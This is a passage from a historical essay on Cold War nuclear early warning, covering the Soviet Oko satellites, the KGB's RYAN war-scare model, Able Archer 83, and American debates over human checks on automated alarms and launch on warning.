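The first generation had been unreliable too. Of the 13 satellites launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground. These charges destroyed 11 of the first 31 satellites before engineers removed them from the design in 1983. Until 1981 the satellites flew in a test arrangement from which they could not observe the American missile bases. Seven were working by mid-1982, and the military formally accepted Oko for service that December. The full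 set of nine, with a geostationary satellite as a backup, was not in place until December 1987.

### How far the evidence goes

Outsiders can find out when a satellite was working much more easily than what happened to its alarms. A working satellite regularly fires its engines to stay in the right orbit, so tracking data show when it stopped working. Podvig used this to check a Soviet claim that the military accepted Oko for limited service in 1978. No more than two satellites were working at any time that year, so he suspects that only the ground station was ready. He could also get the positions of the radars from satellite photographs.

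Outsiders cannot observe messages between command posts in the same way. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* says there is "almost no information" about the command system and relies on a few published reports. Podvig found virtually no documents on false alarms and accidents, so he had to use memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He is still fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

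The people who worked on the system make mistakes and contradict one another. Votintsev dates the 1983 alarm to July instead of September and says that the duty officer did not pass it on, whereas Podvig thinks it went up the chain of command automatically. Gavrilin writes that Oko was on duty in 1976, six years before its formal acceptance. Ryabikhin (2019) writes in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that satellites detect a launch only about a minute before radars do, which cannot be right for an ICBM launched from the middle of the United States.

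### From the computer to the General Staff

The accounts agree on the outline of the chain. The satellites sent their data to Serpukhov-15, a ground station south-west of Moscow, where computers searched it for signs of launches. The station reported to the command post of the warning army, which had run the warning radars and satellites since 1977. The army's officers added their assessment and passed the report to the Air Defence Forces, which informed the General Staff, the high command of the armed forces. A duty officer there had to validate the alarm before contacting the country's leaders. At first, the leaders could only issue the preliminary command, which made a launch possible without ordering it.

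The computers also classified each alarm as "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch". In 1981, the Soviet Union began building a second satellite station in the Far East. Photographs of it from 2012 show an operator's terminal with the same three labels and separate lights for interference and for a false alarm. Another terminal, which exchanged data with the central command post, had room for three digits for the number of targets the satellites had detected in each sector, but only one digit for the number confirmed. It also had a light marked "imitation", presumably for training data.

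Some alarms seem to have gone to the leadership without an officer's approval. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* suggests that the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff normally had to confirm a satellite alarm, but that an alarm with more than a minimum number of signs of attack might go directly to the leadership. Duty officers would then check it against satellite images and other data. Podvig also thinks it possible that the system reported "a massive launch" automatically and the officers' assessments followed. If he is right that the 1983 alarm was sent automatically, the threshold must have been low, since the computers had reported only a few missiles.

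Ryabikhin, a former Soviet Air Force officer, describes even more automation. In his account, the system passed on the threat level automatically, while the operator reported over a separate channel and could argue that the alarm was a mistake. The chief designers defended this by saying that top professionals had written and repeatedly tested the program, whereas an operator had less training and might be upset or frightened. Ryabikhin says the designers eventually removed the channel that let operators look at the satellite's picture. They must have done so after September 1983, because the operators used it that night.

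Sending the largest alarms up immediately saved time. If officers at each level had to approve an alarm before passing it on, they could use up most of the time available. But it also meant that the most frightening alarms reached the General Staff before anyone had checked them.

On 13 January 1978, a senior Communist Party official was visiting a radar site in the Far East, and the commander ran a training program on the live computer to show how the system worked, without telling his superiors. The data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every command post up to the General Staff. According to Podvig, the warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles were due to land. In March 1979 the computers made a similar mistake with the path of an American missile that engineers used for calibration. Neither alarm triggered the procedure for a retaliatory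 launch.

Automatic messages could also go wrong on their way down the chain of command. In the mid-1970s a fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command posts of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the land-based missiles. Only one obeyed, because the officers at the others recognised the order as a mistake.

### Why confirmation came so late

Officers who doubted a satellite alarm could wait for the radars to confirm it, but confirmation would come late in the missiles' flight. A radar cannot detect a missile below its horizon, and the Soviet Union had no warning radars outside its own territory. Podvig estimates that Soviet radars gave about 10 minutes' notice of an ICBM, compared with up to 20 minutes from the American radars in Greenland, Alaska and England. If the flight took 30 minutes, the Soviet radars would confirm the attack about 20 minutes after launch.

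Oko was therefore less useful to Moscow than DSP was to Washington. A satellite could report a launch almost at once, but a leader who insisted on confirmation from a second kind of sensor gained no time to decide, because the radars detected the missiles no earlier than before. The over-the-horizon radars might have solved this problem, since they were also meant to detect missiles just after launch, but by a different physical effect. When Votintsev rejected them, he removed the only early check on the satellites.

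Gavrilin claims that even the early radar network made it possible to launch before the enemy's warheads arrived. Votintsev, who commanded that network, disagrees. He recalls that the radars detected missiles only in the last part of their flight, and that many Soviet ICBMs of the time used liquid fuel and took a long time to prepare for launch.

Oko could not confirm an SLBM attack, so an alarm had to be based on radar alone. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* suggests that the system then applied stricter tests and tracked the targets for longer before it reported an attack. An SLBM from the North Atlantic could reach Moscow in 17 to 22 minutes.

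## RYAN, the Soviet computer estimate of whether war was coming

Radars and satellites could give Soviet leaders only minutes of warning, and in the early 1980s the leaders expected to have even less. NATO planned to base American Pershing II missiles in West Germany from late 1983. The Pershing II had a range of 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow, but Soviet-bloc sources put its range at 2,500. By Soviet calculations, the missile would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advised the White House on intelligence. Strategic warning could give Soviet leaders days instead. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, tried to produce it partly by computer.

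The KGB called the programme RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN when it added the word for "surprise". The name covered both a computer model that scored Soviet power against American power and a worldwide watch for signs that NATO was preparing to attack. The KGB hoped to analyse those signs by computer as well. Much of the later argument about RYAN comes from confusing the model with the watch.

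### A score for the balance of power

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and put it into use in 1979. The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without such a model. The model's database held 40,000 weighted elements covering the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered fresh data, and the State Planning Committee supplied classified figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves. The Politburo reportedly received results monthly.

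The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 for its combined economic, military and political power. The Board reports these values for the Soviet Union:

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score the model had calculated by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

If the model's score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The declassified text also mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of the score falling below that level. Censors removed the start of that sentence, so readers cannot tell who made the claim or how firmly. The Board found no sign that the Soviet military had tied the model to any operational plan.

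All these figures are second-hand. The Board's more than 75 interviews were with American and British officials, and it did not know the individual inputs. The simplest index of this kind would be a weighted average:

index = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is Soviet strength in one element as a percentage of American strength, and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Soviet Union has 80 percent of American military strength and 30 percent of American economic strength. If military strength counts for 60 percent of the total, the index is 60, which counts as safe. If it counts for 30 percent, the index is 45, and if it counts for 20 percent, the index is 40, the danger line. The index falls only because the analysts have changed their opinion of how much military strength matters.

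Having 40,000 inputs would not solve this. If the inputs are weighted equally and each has an independent random error of about 20 points, the errors largely cancel, leaving an error of about 0.1 point in the average. But averaging does not remove an error common to all the inputs. If analysts consistently underrated Soviet strength by five points, the index would be five points too low, enough to lower it from 45 to 40.

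Even a correct score would be weak evidence of a coming attack. A fall from 60 to 45 could mean that Soviet power had shrunk by a quarter or that American power had grown by a third, and either could happen without anyone in Washington deciding on war. KGB analysts linked the score to the risk of attack by assuming that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority. They had no record of past nuclear first strikes to test this assumption against, and the United States had held a large nuclear lead in the 1950s without attacking, which was evidence against it.

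The index also measured overall power instead of the force that would survive an attack, which is what matters in Wohlstetter's test of deterrence. The Board thought the model would have shown that, after a surprise attack, the Soviet Union could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its wartime objectives. A military planner would consider that a failure, but some 1,500 nuclear warheads would still land on the United States and its allies. The estimate came from American simulations of a nuclear exchange, which may have had little in common with a Soviet index that included currency reserves.

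The Board did have a plausible explanation for why Soviet leaders might trust such a number: almost all of them had trained as engineers.

### Parking lots, blood banks and museums

An index of national power changes too slowly to show when an attack is coming, so the KGB also needed reports from abroad. In May 1981 its chief, Yuri Andropov, told a KGB conference that the new American administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. He ordered a special institute within the service to prepare the first instructions for KGB stations by November. In February 1983, when Andropov led the country, headquarters sent the London station a standing order to look for preparations for a nuclear attack. Headquarters estimated that the strike would come 7 to 10 days after NATO's preliminary decision.

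The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) listed signs for officers to look for, which Miles describes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Some were military, such as extra maintenance on nuclear missiles or the issue of protective suits to troops. Others were more domestic, such as unusually full parking lots at government buildings, secretaries arriving at odd hours, and officials abruptly leaving dinners and balls. Officers were also to look for blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, large transfers of money to Swiss banks, and museums closing to evacuate their exhibits.

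Watching for such signs made some sense, because a government that expected nuclear retaliation would probably try to protect its leaders, blood supplies and records, and might find those preparations harder to hide than its war plans. But an indicator is useful only if it is much more common before an attack than at other times. Hospitals ask for blood donations every year, and officials work late in any crisis, including one they are trying to end peacefully.

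Soviet officers understood part of the problem. In August 1984 a KGB general named Shapkin explained the system to the Stasi, the East German security service. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984), a summary of the talks by the Stasi's foreign intelligence chief, records that Shapkin warned against being deceived by a large number of indicators. He added that about a third of NATO's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a real attack might not set off every indicator on the list. The list could therefore give a false alarm or miss a real attack. Shapkin wanted spies to obtain the enemy's actual decisions and documents, and saw the list as a substitute where they could not.

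The KGB had created a division to run RYAN only the month before. It had set aside 300 posts across the service, about 15 of them for a round-the-clock watch on the indicators. Shapkin also warned that computer projects could fail if their designers did not first settle the logic, software and compatibility.

### How weak reports came to look like evidence

From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report on RYAN every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. Regular reports of nothing unusual would have shown headquarters what normal life looked like, but the London station often missed the deadline and tended to report whatever sounded alarming.

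None of the London officers who worked on RYAN's political reporting believed an attack was imminent, according to the Board. Two of them told the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken. They suspected the station was partly to blame, because it had been sending alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters. In March 1984 it sent a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message that month after listening to the BBC. Headquarters singled out a report on a local campaign for blood donors as especially interesting.

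KGB officers normally left specific sources out of their field reports, so an analyst in Moscow could not easily tell a newspaper story from a secret, or notice that several reports repeated the same story. Counting those repetitions as separate evidence can greatly exaggerate the risk of war. Ten independent reports that each double the odds of war together multiply them by 1,024, but ten reports based on the same newspaper article should only double them. The officers also left out their private doubts, which might have corrected the total. Headquarters then used the results to justify asking for more reports, so the volume of evidence partly reflected Moscow's own anxiety.

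The Board called this a self-reinforcing cycle. Much of the detail probably came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, and it may not describe every station. But Miles, who distrusts Gordievsky on other points, quotes him as saying that stations had to report alarming information even when they doubted it.

A computer would have made the problem worse if it had counted such reports as independent. But people could also break the cycle. When the acting station chief in London raised RYAN with a senior colleague in Moscow in early 1985, the colleague replied with "a strong Russian expletive". The reporting continued, but more calmly. In October 1986 the KGB (1986) still included Western precautions against terrorism in its monthly review of attack indicators, but in May 1988 the KGB (1988) found NATO's activity essentially ordinary.

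### Able Archer 83 and the argument over Soviet fear

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, its annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the scenario, a conventional war in Europe escalated to limited nuclear strikes and then to an all-out attack. Soviet military planners were used to the idea that an exercise could hide a real attack, and their own exercises often portrayed NATO attacking this way.

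The Board concluded that Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American first strike and that Able Archer worried them. Its strongest evidence is the Soviet military response. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and crews moved nuclear weapons from storage by helicopter. From 4 to 10 November, commanders suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. The Soviet Union also flew more than 36 intelligence missions, far more than during earlier Able Archers. The National Security Archive adds that the 1983 exercise had unfamiliar features, such as new release procedures, and that the wider series of manoeuvres included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers.

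The CIA historian Benjamin Fischer, in *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), also thought the Soviet fear was more genuine than propagandistic. He was more cautious about Able Archer itself and acknowledged that no document supported Gordievsky's specific claims about it. Senior Soviet officials told interviewers that the exercise had never come to the leadership's attention.

Miles goes further and argues that there was no war scare over Able Archer. He uses East German and Czechoslovak archives to show that Warsaw Pact intelligence knew the script in advance and described the exercise as routine. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo held an emergency meeting after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner that September, but its first two meetings after Able Archer dealt mainly with domestic business. Miles accepts that some Soviet units raised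 their alert level, but sees this as a normal response to a large NATO exercise. He adds that commanders told missile crews the reason for the alert was the 7 November holiday.

Miles also argues that RYAN could not have warned of an attack, because it was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the central decisions had not yet been made, and the KGB did not settle its final list of 292 indicators until 1986. Wolf's account of the unfinished organisation in August 1984 supports this. Miles's argument is good against the idea that a computer processed the indicators and warned of an attack in November 1983. It is weaker against the Board, which was describing both a separate model, in use since 1979, and officers who sent their reports by ordinary telegram. Headquarters could read those reports without a finished computer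 system.

Miles also argues that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear weapons, which would be odd if Soviet commanders feared a disguised attack. The Board gives later dates, with flights suspended until 10 November and forces back to normal by the 11th. According to an after-action report quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Able Archer 83 War Scare* (2013), the exercise's second round of nuclear strikes came on the morning of the 11th. If the Board's dates are right, the alert covered most of the period that should have worried Soviet commanders.

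Both sides rely on flawed witnesses. Gordievsky was in London and could not see what the leadership was thinking, while retired Soviet generals had reason to deny that they had panicked. The East German and Czechoslovak files are better evidence, but they mostly show what Moscow's allies thought, and much of the Soviet record is still closed. Miles argues persuasively that the leadership was not close to ordering a pre-emptive strike. The Board also makes a persuasive case that some Soviet forces took precautions that were unusual for an exercise, though it conceded that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge.

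There is even less evidence that the computer model drove events. The Board said the model's influence on the Politburo was unclear. The reported score for 1984 was 45, still above the danger line, and the KGB's sense of urgency was fading by the middle of that year. If the leaders had relied on the score, they should have been growing more afraid.

### American indicator lists

American intelligence also kept lists of warning indicators and had doubts about them early on. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–61* (1961) reproduces a forecast that dependable military indicators would become scarcer as missiles grew more important, because missiles need fewer visible preparations than armies. The American system made the opposite mistake to RYAN's in 1983, when the Soviet alert during Able Archer set off no alarm and analysts assumed that units they had no information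 about had not raised their readiness. In June 1984 the CIA's director sent President Reagan a list of worrying Soviet actions, including the conversion of tractor plants to make tanks. He gave particular weight to expensive actions, since a government is less likely to spend that much on propaganda. The American officers in charge of Able Archer had no such guidance. They saw signs that Soviet forces were going on alert and chose not to raise their own readiness. The Board thought this decision was correct but attributed it to instinct.

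## The American view that people checking machines made warning safe to act on

The American officers who held back during Able Archer had only instinct to guide them. Officials in Washington thought they had a better guide for alarms from satellites and radars, because trained people could compare several sensors and follow a set procedure. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, defended this view after false alarms in November 1979 and June 1980. In *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a memorandum to Carter, he argued that missiles flew so fast that the warning system had to be partly automatic. He wrote that the automatic parts would sometimes give misleading indications, but that the Defense Department had expected this and built in "human safeguards". Brown was confident that these would "catch all false-alerts no matter how they are generated".

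Brown claimed that nobody would do anything irreversible because of a false alarm, not that the computers were reliable. A month later he warned Carter that some unrelated malfunction might cause another false alarm. Hart and Goldwater likewise wrote in their report to the Senate that the country depended on its computers but "we are not controlled by them", because only trained people could order any action. According to the National Security Archive, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie told the Soviet ambassador that the "interposition of human judgment" kept false signals from creating a danger of war.

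For this to work, the people needed evidence that did not come from the faulty machine, and enough time to look at it.

### Two kinds of evidence

The people checking warnings got their evidence through dual phenomenology, the rule that infrared satellites and radars should both detect an attack. Hart and Goldwater called it a "fundamental and critical design feature" of American warning. A sunlit cloud can cause a false alarm in a satellite, and the Moon caused one in the radar at Thule, but neither should cause one in both kinds of sensor.

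A rough calculation shows why this was so reassuring. Suppose, with invented figures, that the satellites and the radars each produce one convincing false alarm a year, that each alarm lasts ten minutes, and that the causes are unrelated. The two alarms overlap only if they start within ten minutes of each other, a window of 20 minutes in a year of 525,600, so this should happen about once in 26,000 years. Analysts at the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas reasoned similarly when they studied whether the United States could launch its missiles on warning, and called the chance of matching false alarms from two systems "infinitesimal". The National Security Archive (2019) notes that later analysts were less certain.

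The calculation covers the sensors but not the computers that combine their reports. A single fault at NORAD could put a whole imaginary attack on the screens, so the direct lines from some sensors to SAC and the Pentagon mattered as much as the physics. Brown said these lines let officers at SAC and the Pentagon recognize the November 1979 alarm as false in less than a minute. His account is attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a memorandum by William Odom, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski.

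In practice, officers applied the dual phenomenology standard with some freedom. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, Odom joined a call about a reported submarine-launched missile. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with high confidence, that it would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that the duty officer at the Pentagon had considered bringing Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff into the call. The officer decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

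A second radar would have used the same physical effect as the first, so the officer was applying a looser rule than dual phenomenology. He was also using time as a check, which is possible only if the country can tolerate the first missile landing.

The order in which sensors reported could also help people judge a warning. In June 1978, a computer error in PARCS, the radar in North Dakota, led to a seven-minute emergency call. Odom (1978) noted in *Daily Report Item* that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the start, because PARCS should have been one of the last sensors to detect one.

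Even two accurate sensors could not show the purpose of a launch. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, for troop training. One missile's possible impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon (Odom, 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*). The missiles were real, but officers still had to determine that the launches were not an attack.

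### Three conferences

Officers made these judgements in telephone conferences, which drew in more senior people as the threat seemed more serious:

| Conference | Who took part | What could follow | The president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at NORAD, SAC, the NMCC and the alternate centre at Fort Ritchie | NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat; SAC could alert its bomber crews | Not involved |
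| Threat assessment | More senior people as well, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Steps to help forces survive, such as sending up airborne command posts | Not on the line, though White House staff were |
| Missile attack | All the senior officials, including the defense secretary | A decision on retaliation | Joined if the most senior person on the call thought it necessary |

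Missile display conferences were routine. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 between January 1979 and June 1980 that did not involve a threatening or ambiguous launch, many of them held because someone had moved or adjusted a sensor. Another 147, about two a week, dealt with a possible threat to North America. Only four alarms in that period led to a threat assessment conference.

In *Mad Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) wrote that threat assessment conferences had taken place only "a handful of times in total". This estimate is probably too low, because Odom counted three in the first half of 1978 alone.

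By 1977, a threat assessment conference had to become a missile attack conference immediately if NORAD had medium or high confidence that an attack was under way. As of October 1980, nobody had convened a missile attack conference for a real alarm. Carter rehearsed one on 6 October 1977, becoming the first president to take part in such an exercise, according to the National Security Archive (2024). The planners chose to simulate an ICBM attack because it left "time for dialogue", which an SLBM attack would not.

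More than 20 people were on the line during the rehearsal, and Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, remembers Carter asking how he could take advice from people when he did not know who they were. Carter also wanted a checklist shorter than the thick handbook of options, which had been written without presidential guidance. Brzezinski then told the Pentagon to keep later exercises small. The surviving papers suggest that the scenario was a genuine Soviet attack, so Carter practised responding to one but probably did not practise recognising a false alarm.

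### Why bomber crews started their engines on doubtful data

When a warning appeared, SAC could send its bomber crews to their aircraft and have them start the engines before anyone was sure the warning was real. Brown thought this was a necessary part of a safer arrangement, though critics might see it as the first step towards war. In the 1950s and 1960s, SAC had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air. Better warning let it keep them all on the ground, provided that crews prepared to leave at any sign of missiles, "however unlikely".

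Brown's reasoning depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, B the loss from waiting if it is real, and C the cost of acting if it is not. Acting at once makes sense when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

If losing the bombers would be 10,000 times as bad as starting their engines for nothing, crews should run to their aircraft even when the chance of an attack is only about 1 in 10,000. But if starting a nuclear war by mistake would be 100 times as bad as losing the missiles in their silos, leaders should be more than 99 percent sure of an attack before they launch. These figures are invented, but they show how the same doubtful report could justify alerting the bombers and still fall far short of justifying a launch.

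Hart and Goldwater agreed that the alerts were prudent. SAC's commander needed the authority to take these "modest steps" alone because a bomber might have only a few minutes to escape, and senior civilian and military leaders still controlled the many further steps before it could attack.

SAC did not have to react to every indication. After June 1980 it told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should first compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. This check was simple, and SAC could have required it earlier.

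A needless alert burned fuel, but it also carried a danger that was harder to measure. Reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with one of their own, starting a chain reaction. One official could only hope that the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones.

### Why NORAD judged the attack and SAC answered it

NORAD assessed whether an attack was real, and SAC controlled the land-based missiles and bombers that would be used to retaliate. By 1980 this division looked untidy, because the Air Force had assigned the warning sensors to SAC and communications to another command, leaving NORAD with its command post and the responsibility for interpreting the data. Hart and Goldwater wanted a single commander to manage all the equipment, and SAC was an obvious candidate.

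The senators then asked whether SAC should take over assessment as well, and found nobody who favoured it. Both jobs would have to be done at a moment of "incredible tension and pressure", and they called for different kinds of judgement. The senators recommended keeping them separate, but admitted that the question had received little or no formal study. The best argument for separation may be that a commander who expects to lose missiles unless they are launched soon has a motive to believe the alarm.

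The Pentagon strengthened the division of work between machines and people after the June alarms. NORAD's commander now had to determine that the country was under attack before anyone went beyond basic precautions. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Brzezinski (1980) told Carter that a secure telephone line would stay open between the command centres so that people could override a false computer warning faster. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980) describes a call to explain the new procedures to every command, but censors removed the procedures before the document's release in 2025, so outsiders cannot judge the full set of changes.

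The separation weakened later. US Strategic Command took over SAC's role after the Cold War and briefs the president on the options for retaliation. According to Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, the command also became more central to assessing an attack.

### How confidence in warning supported launch on warning

If people could reliably tell a real attack from a false one within minutes, a president might safely launch missiles before the enemy's warheads arrived. American officials were slow to accept this. In 1960 the National Security Council's planners doubted that American doctrine would allow anyone to fire "irrecallable" missiles on warning data alone. In 1968 SAC's planners worried about a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to stop the missiles from launching. They thought "fire on warning"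 was the best military answer but "politically unacceptable", and hoped that better warning systems might change that. In May 1970 the chief American arms negotiator was still quoting to his Soviet counterparts the defense secretary's hope that no administration would ever adopt such a strategy.

In the 1970s, better satellites and the growing threat to the Minuteman silos made acting on warning more attractive. Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence analyst, argued that "unambiguous warning" would give the president an alternative to waiting for the attack to land. He suggested a limited strike in response, with 200 to 300 Minuteman missiles aimed at military targets away from cities. The National Security Archive doubts that a strike that large would have prevented escalation.

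The missiles also had to leave in time. McDonnell Douglas's analysts allowed about 15 minutes for the order to reach the crews and be carried out, including 11 minutes for the crews to act on it. Blair, who served on one of those crews, says launching took at most three minutes by the early 1970s. RAND estimated in 1975 that the missiles would reach high altitude seven minutes after the president's decision. RAND's estimate would leave leaders a little over 20 minutes to assess an ICBM attack and decide whether to launch, while McDonnell Douglas's would leave them less than 15.

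Supporters cared most about deterrence. Brown wrote in the early 1970s, before he was defense secretary, that the ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make an attack on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. This ability could deter the Soviet Union even if its planners were unsure that the missiles would be launched in time. Suppose a Soviet strike would destroy 900 of 1,000 Minutemen if they stayed in their silos. If Soviet planners saw a one-in-three chance that all 1,000 would launch first, they would have to expect an average of 400 to escape destruction instead of 100.

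This is why officials valued ambiguity. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational" to the Soviets on this point. Fred Iklé, who ran the arms control agency, called launch on warning "accident prone". Secretary of State Henry Kissinger replied that the government could ensure missiles never launched without "presidential authority". Kissinger was addressing unauthorized launches, but Iklé also worried that a president might order a launch by mistake.

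RAND's analysts wanted the United States to build the capability for its deterrent value without announcing a policy of using it. The Air Force once proposed a demonstration, in which a satellite warning would prompt the test launch of a Minuteman, but the Pentagon cancelled it, perhaps because it was too controversial.

The option entered the American war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), in October 1979 and at first used only Minuteman missiles. Brown had approved work on such an option as an "interim measure designed to strengthen deterrence" while the silos remained vulnerable. His officials had expected it to be ready in 1981 or 1982. During the 1980s planners expanded it into a major attack option that also used bombers and submarine-launched missiles.

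### Objections from inside

Odom wanted Brown to take the option out of the plan. Soon after the call about the missile off Oregon, he argued that American warning was "just not good enough" to show whether the country's ICBMs were being attacked. He also thought the planners had chosen poor targets. Many of the missiles would hit Soviet silos that were already empty, and their explosions could destroy the incoming warheads of any larger American attack that followed a few minutes later.

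The call had shown Odom how making the decision might feel. He found it "chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. Odom wrote that the White House could have put Carter on the line instantly, but that Carter would have had "only the uncertain data", too little for a confident decision.

Defense Department analysts had reached a similar view in 1978. They accepted that the option might strengthen deterrence, but said the president and every possible successor would need to know the warning system thoroughly and be ready to decide almost at once. If the president became unreachable, somebody would have to transfer authority to a well-briefed survivor within minutes. They wrote that the president could decide to retaliate that quickly, but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

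Reagan administration officials who studied the timing in mid-1981 were even more pessimistic. In one scenario, only 3.5 minutes passed between the first submarine-launched missile breaking the surface and attacks on the command system. No combination of equipment and procedures would allow officials to assess the warning, decide and order a launch in that time, even with American forces already on high alert.

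Blair's deeper criticism was that once launch under attack was part of the war plan, older safeguards weakened, including the need to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already struck. Some evidence suggests the standard had been stricter before then. Burr reads the 1960 planning paper as tacitly allowing a missile launch only after confirmed nuclear explosions. In 1970 an official panel on the Defense Department thought that without such confirmation, perhaps no president could be sure an attack was under way. The Joint Chiefs later defined launch under attack as a launch after tactical warning and "prior to first impact", so an explosion could no longer serve as proof.

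In *Mad Fiction*, Blair wrote that SAC added to the pressure by assigning essential targets to ICBMs that would survive only if they were launched on warning. A president who waited would therefore wreck the plan. General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, said that the planners had "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". Butler knew the plan firsthand, but he gave this account after he had begun campaigning against nuclear weapons.

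Blair's dating is less certain, because he recalls practising launch on warning about a hundred times as a young officer between 1972 and 1974, well before the option entered the plan. These drills do not refute his dating, since a launch crew would carry out the same order whether or not the president had waited for an explosion. But they suggest that the 1979 plan partly formalised something SAC already did.

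### The defenders' replies

Defenders answered that having the option to launch on warning did not oblige anyone to use it. In his 1980 directive on nuclear weapons, Carter called for prepared options to launch vulnerable ICBMs on warning but stated that doing so was not American policy. Reagan wrote in his own directive that the country should not rely on launch on warning irrevocably. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an alarm would have led automatically to a launch, but it is less convincing against Butler, who described the pressure on a president who was still legally free to wait.

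They also pointed to the system's record. Lieutenant General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, told Congress in 1981 that the system was effective and had improved since the false alarms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Home-front shield needs replacing, Congress told* (1981). But GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". A more recent opinion piece in Warrior Maven, a defence publication, calls such fears greatly exaggerated because no alarm has ever led to a missile attack conference. That is good evidence that officers could screen out the alarms they received, but much weaker evidence of how a president would handle one that got past them, since no president had faced that situation.

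Waiting was also dangerous, since a decapitating strike might prevent any retaliation. Blair himself believed that neither superpower's command system could survive a well-aimed strike. Odom saw this as a reason to repair the command system rather than to launch sooner. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, in June 1980, he urged Brzezinski to speed up programmes that would let the president absorb even a very large attack and still choose when to respond, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

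## The Soviet view that retaliation should wait for nuclear explosions

Odom wanted the president to be able to absorb an attack and decide later how to respond. Soviet planners had chosen much the same goal in 1969, according to Pavel Podvig, who runs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project. In his reconstruction, they distrusted warning data so much that they designed a procedure that required no irreversible action until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. His main sources are Gennady Khromov, whose handwritten notes define the Soviet options; a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a retired officer who had worked on nuclear command systems; and the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's leadership on the arms industry.

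### The "small civil war"

For most of the 1960s, Soviet planners gave little thought to how they would use their missiles in a war. They expected a crisis to give them time to prepare, and assumed that enough missiles would survive an attack or be launched before it arrived. By the end of the decade, the Soviet Union had about 1,000 light missiles and 200 heavy ones in weak silos. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021) concludes that the military's main option was probably to strike first, because it could not rely on such vulnerable missiles to reach the United States any other way.

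The argument over whether to keep this arrangement became known as the "small civil war". Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, wanted large numbers of cheap missiles and the option of a pre-emptive strike. The minister in charge of building missiles and Vladimir Chelomey, who had designed the light missile, supported him. Their opponents wanted stronger silos and a force that could retaliate after an attack. They included Yuri Mozzhorin, the head of the main missile research institute, and Dmitry Ustinov, the party secretary responsible for the arms industry.

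Some of the participants described the quarrel to John Hines, an American analyst who interviewed former Soviet officials in the early 1990s. Hines (1995) reports in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* that a deputy defence minister complained in 1966 that the money for stronger silos would buy 72 more launchers. Mozzhorin asked why they should stop there, when they could use wood and build even more. Besides the cost, Grechko objected because he remembered the German surprise attack of 1941 and reportedly did not want the country to wait again to be "struck on the head".

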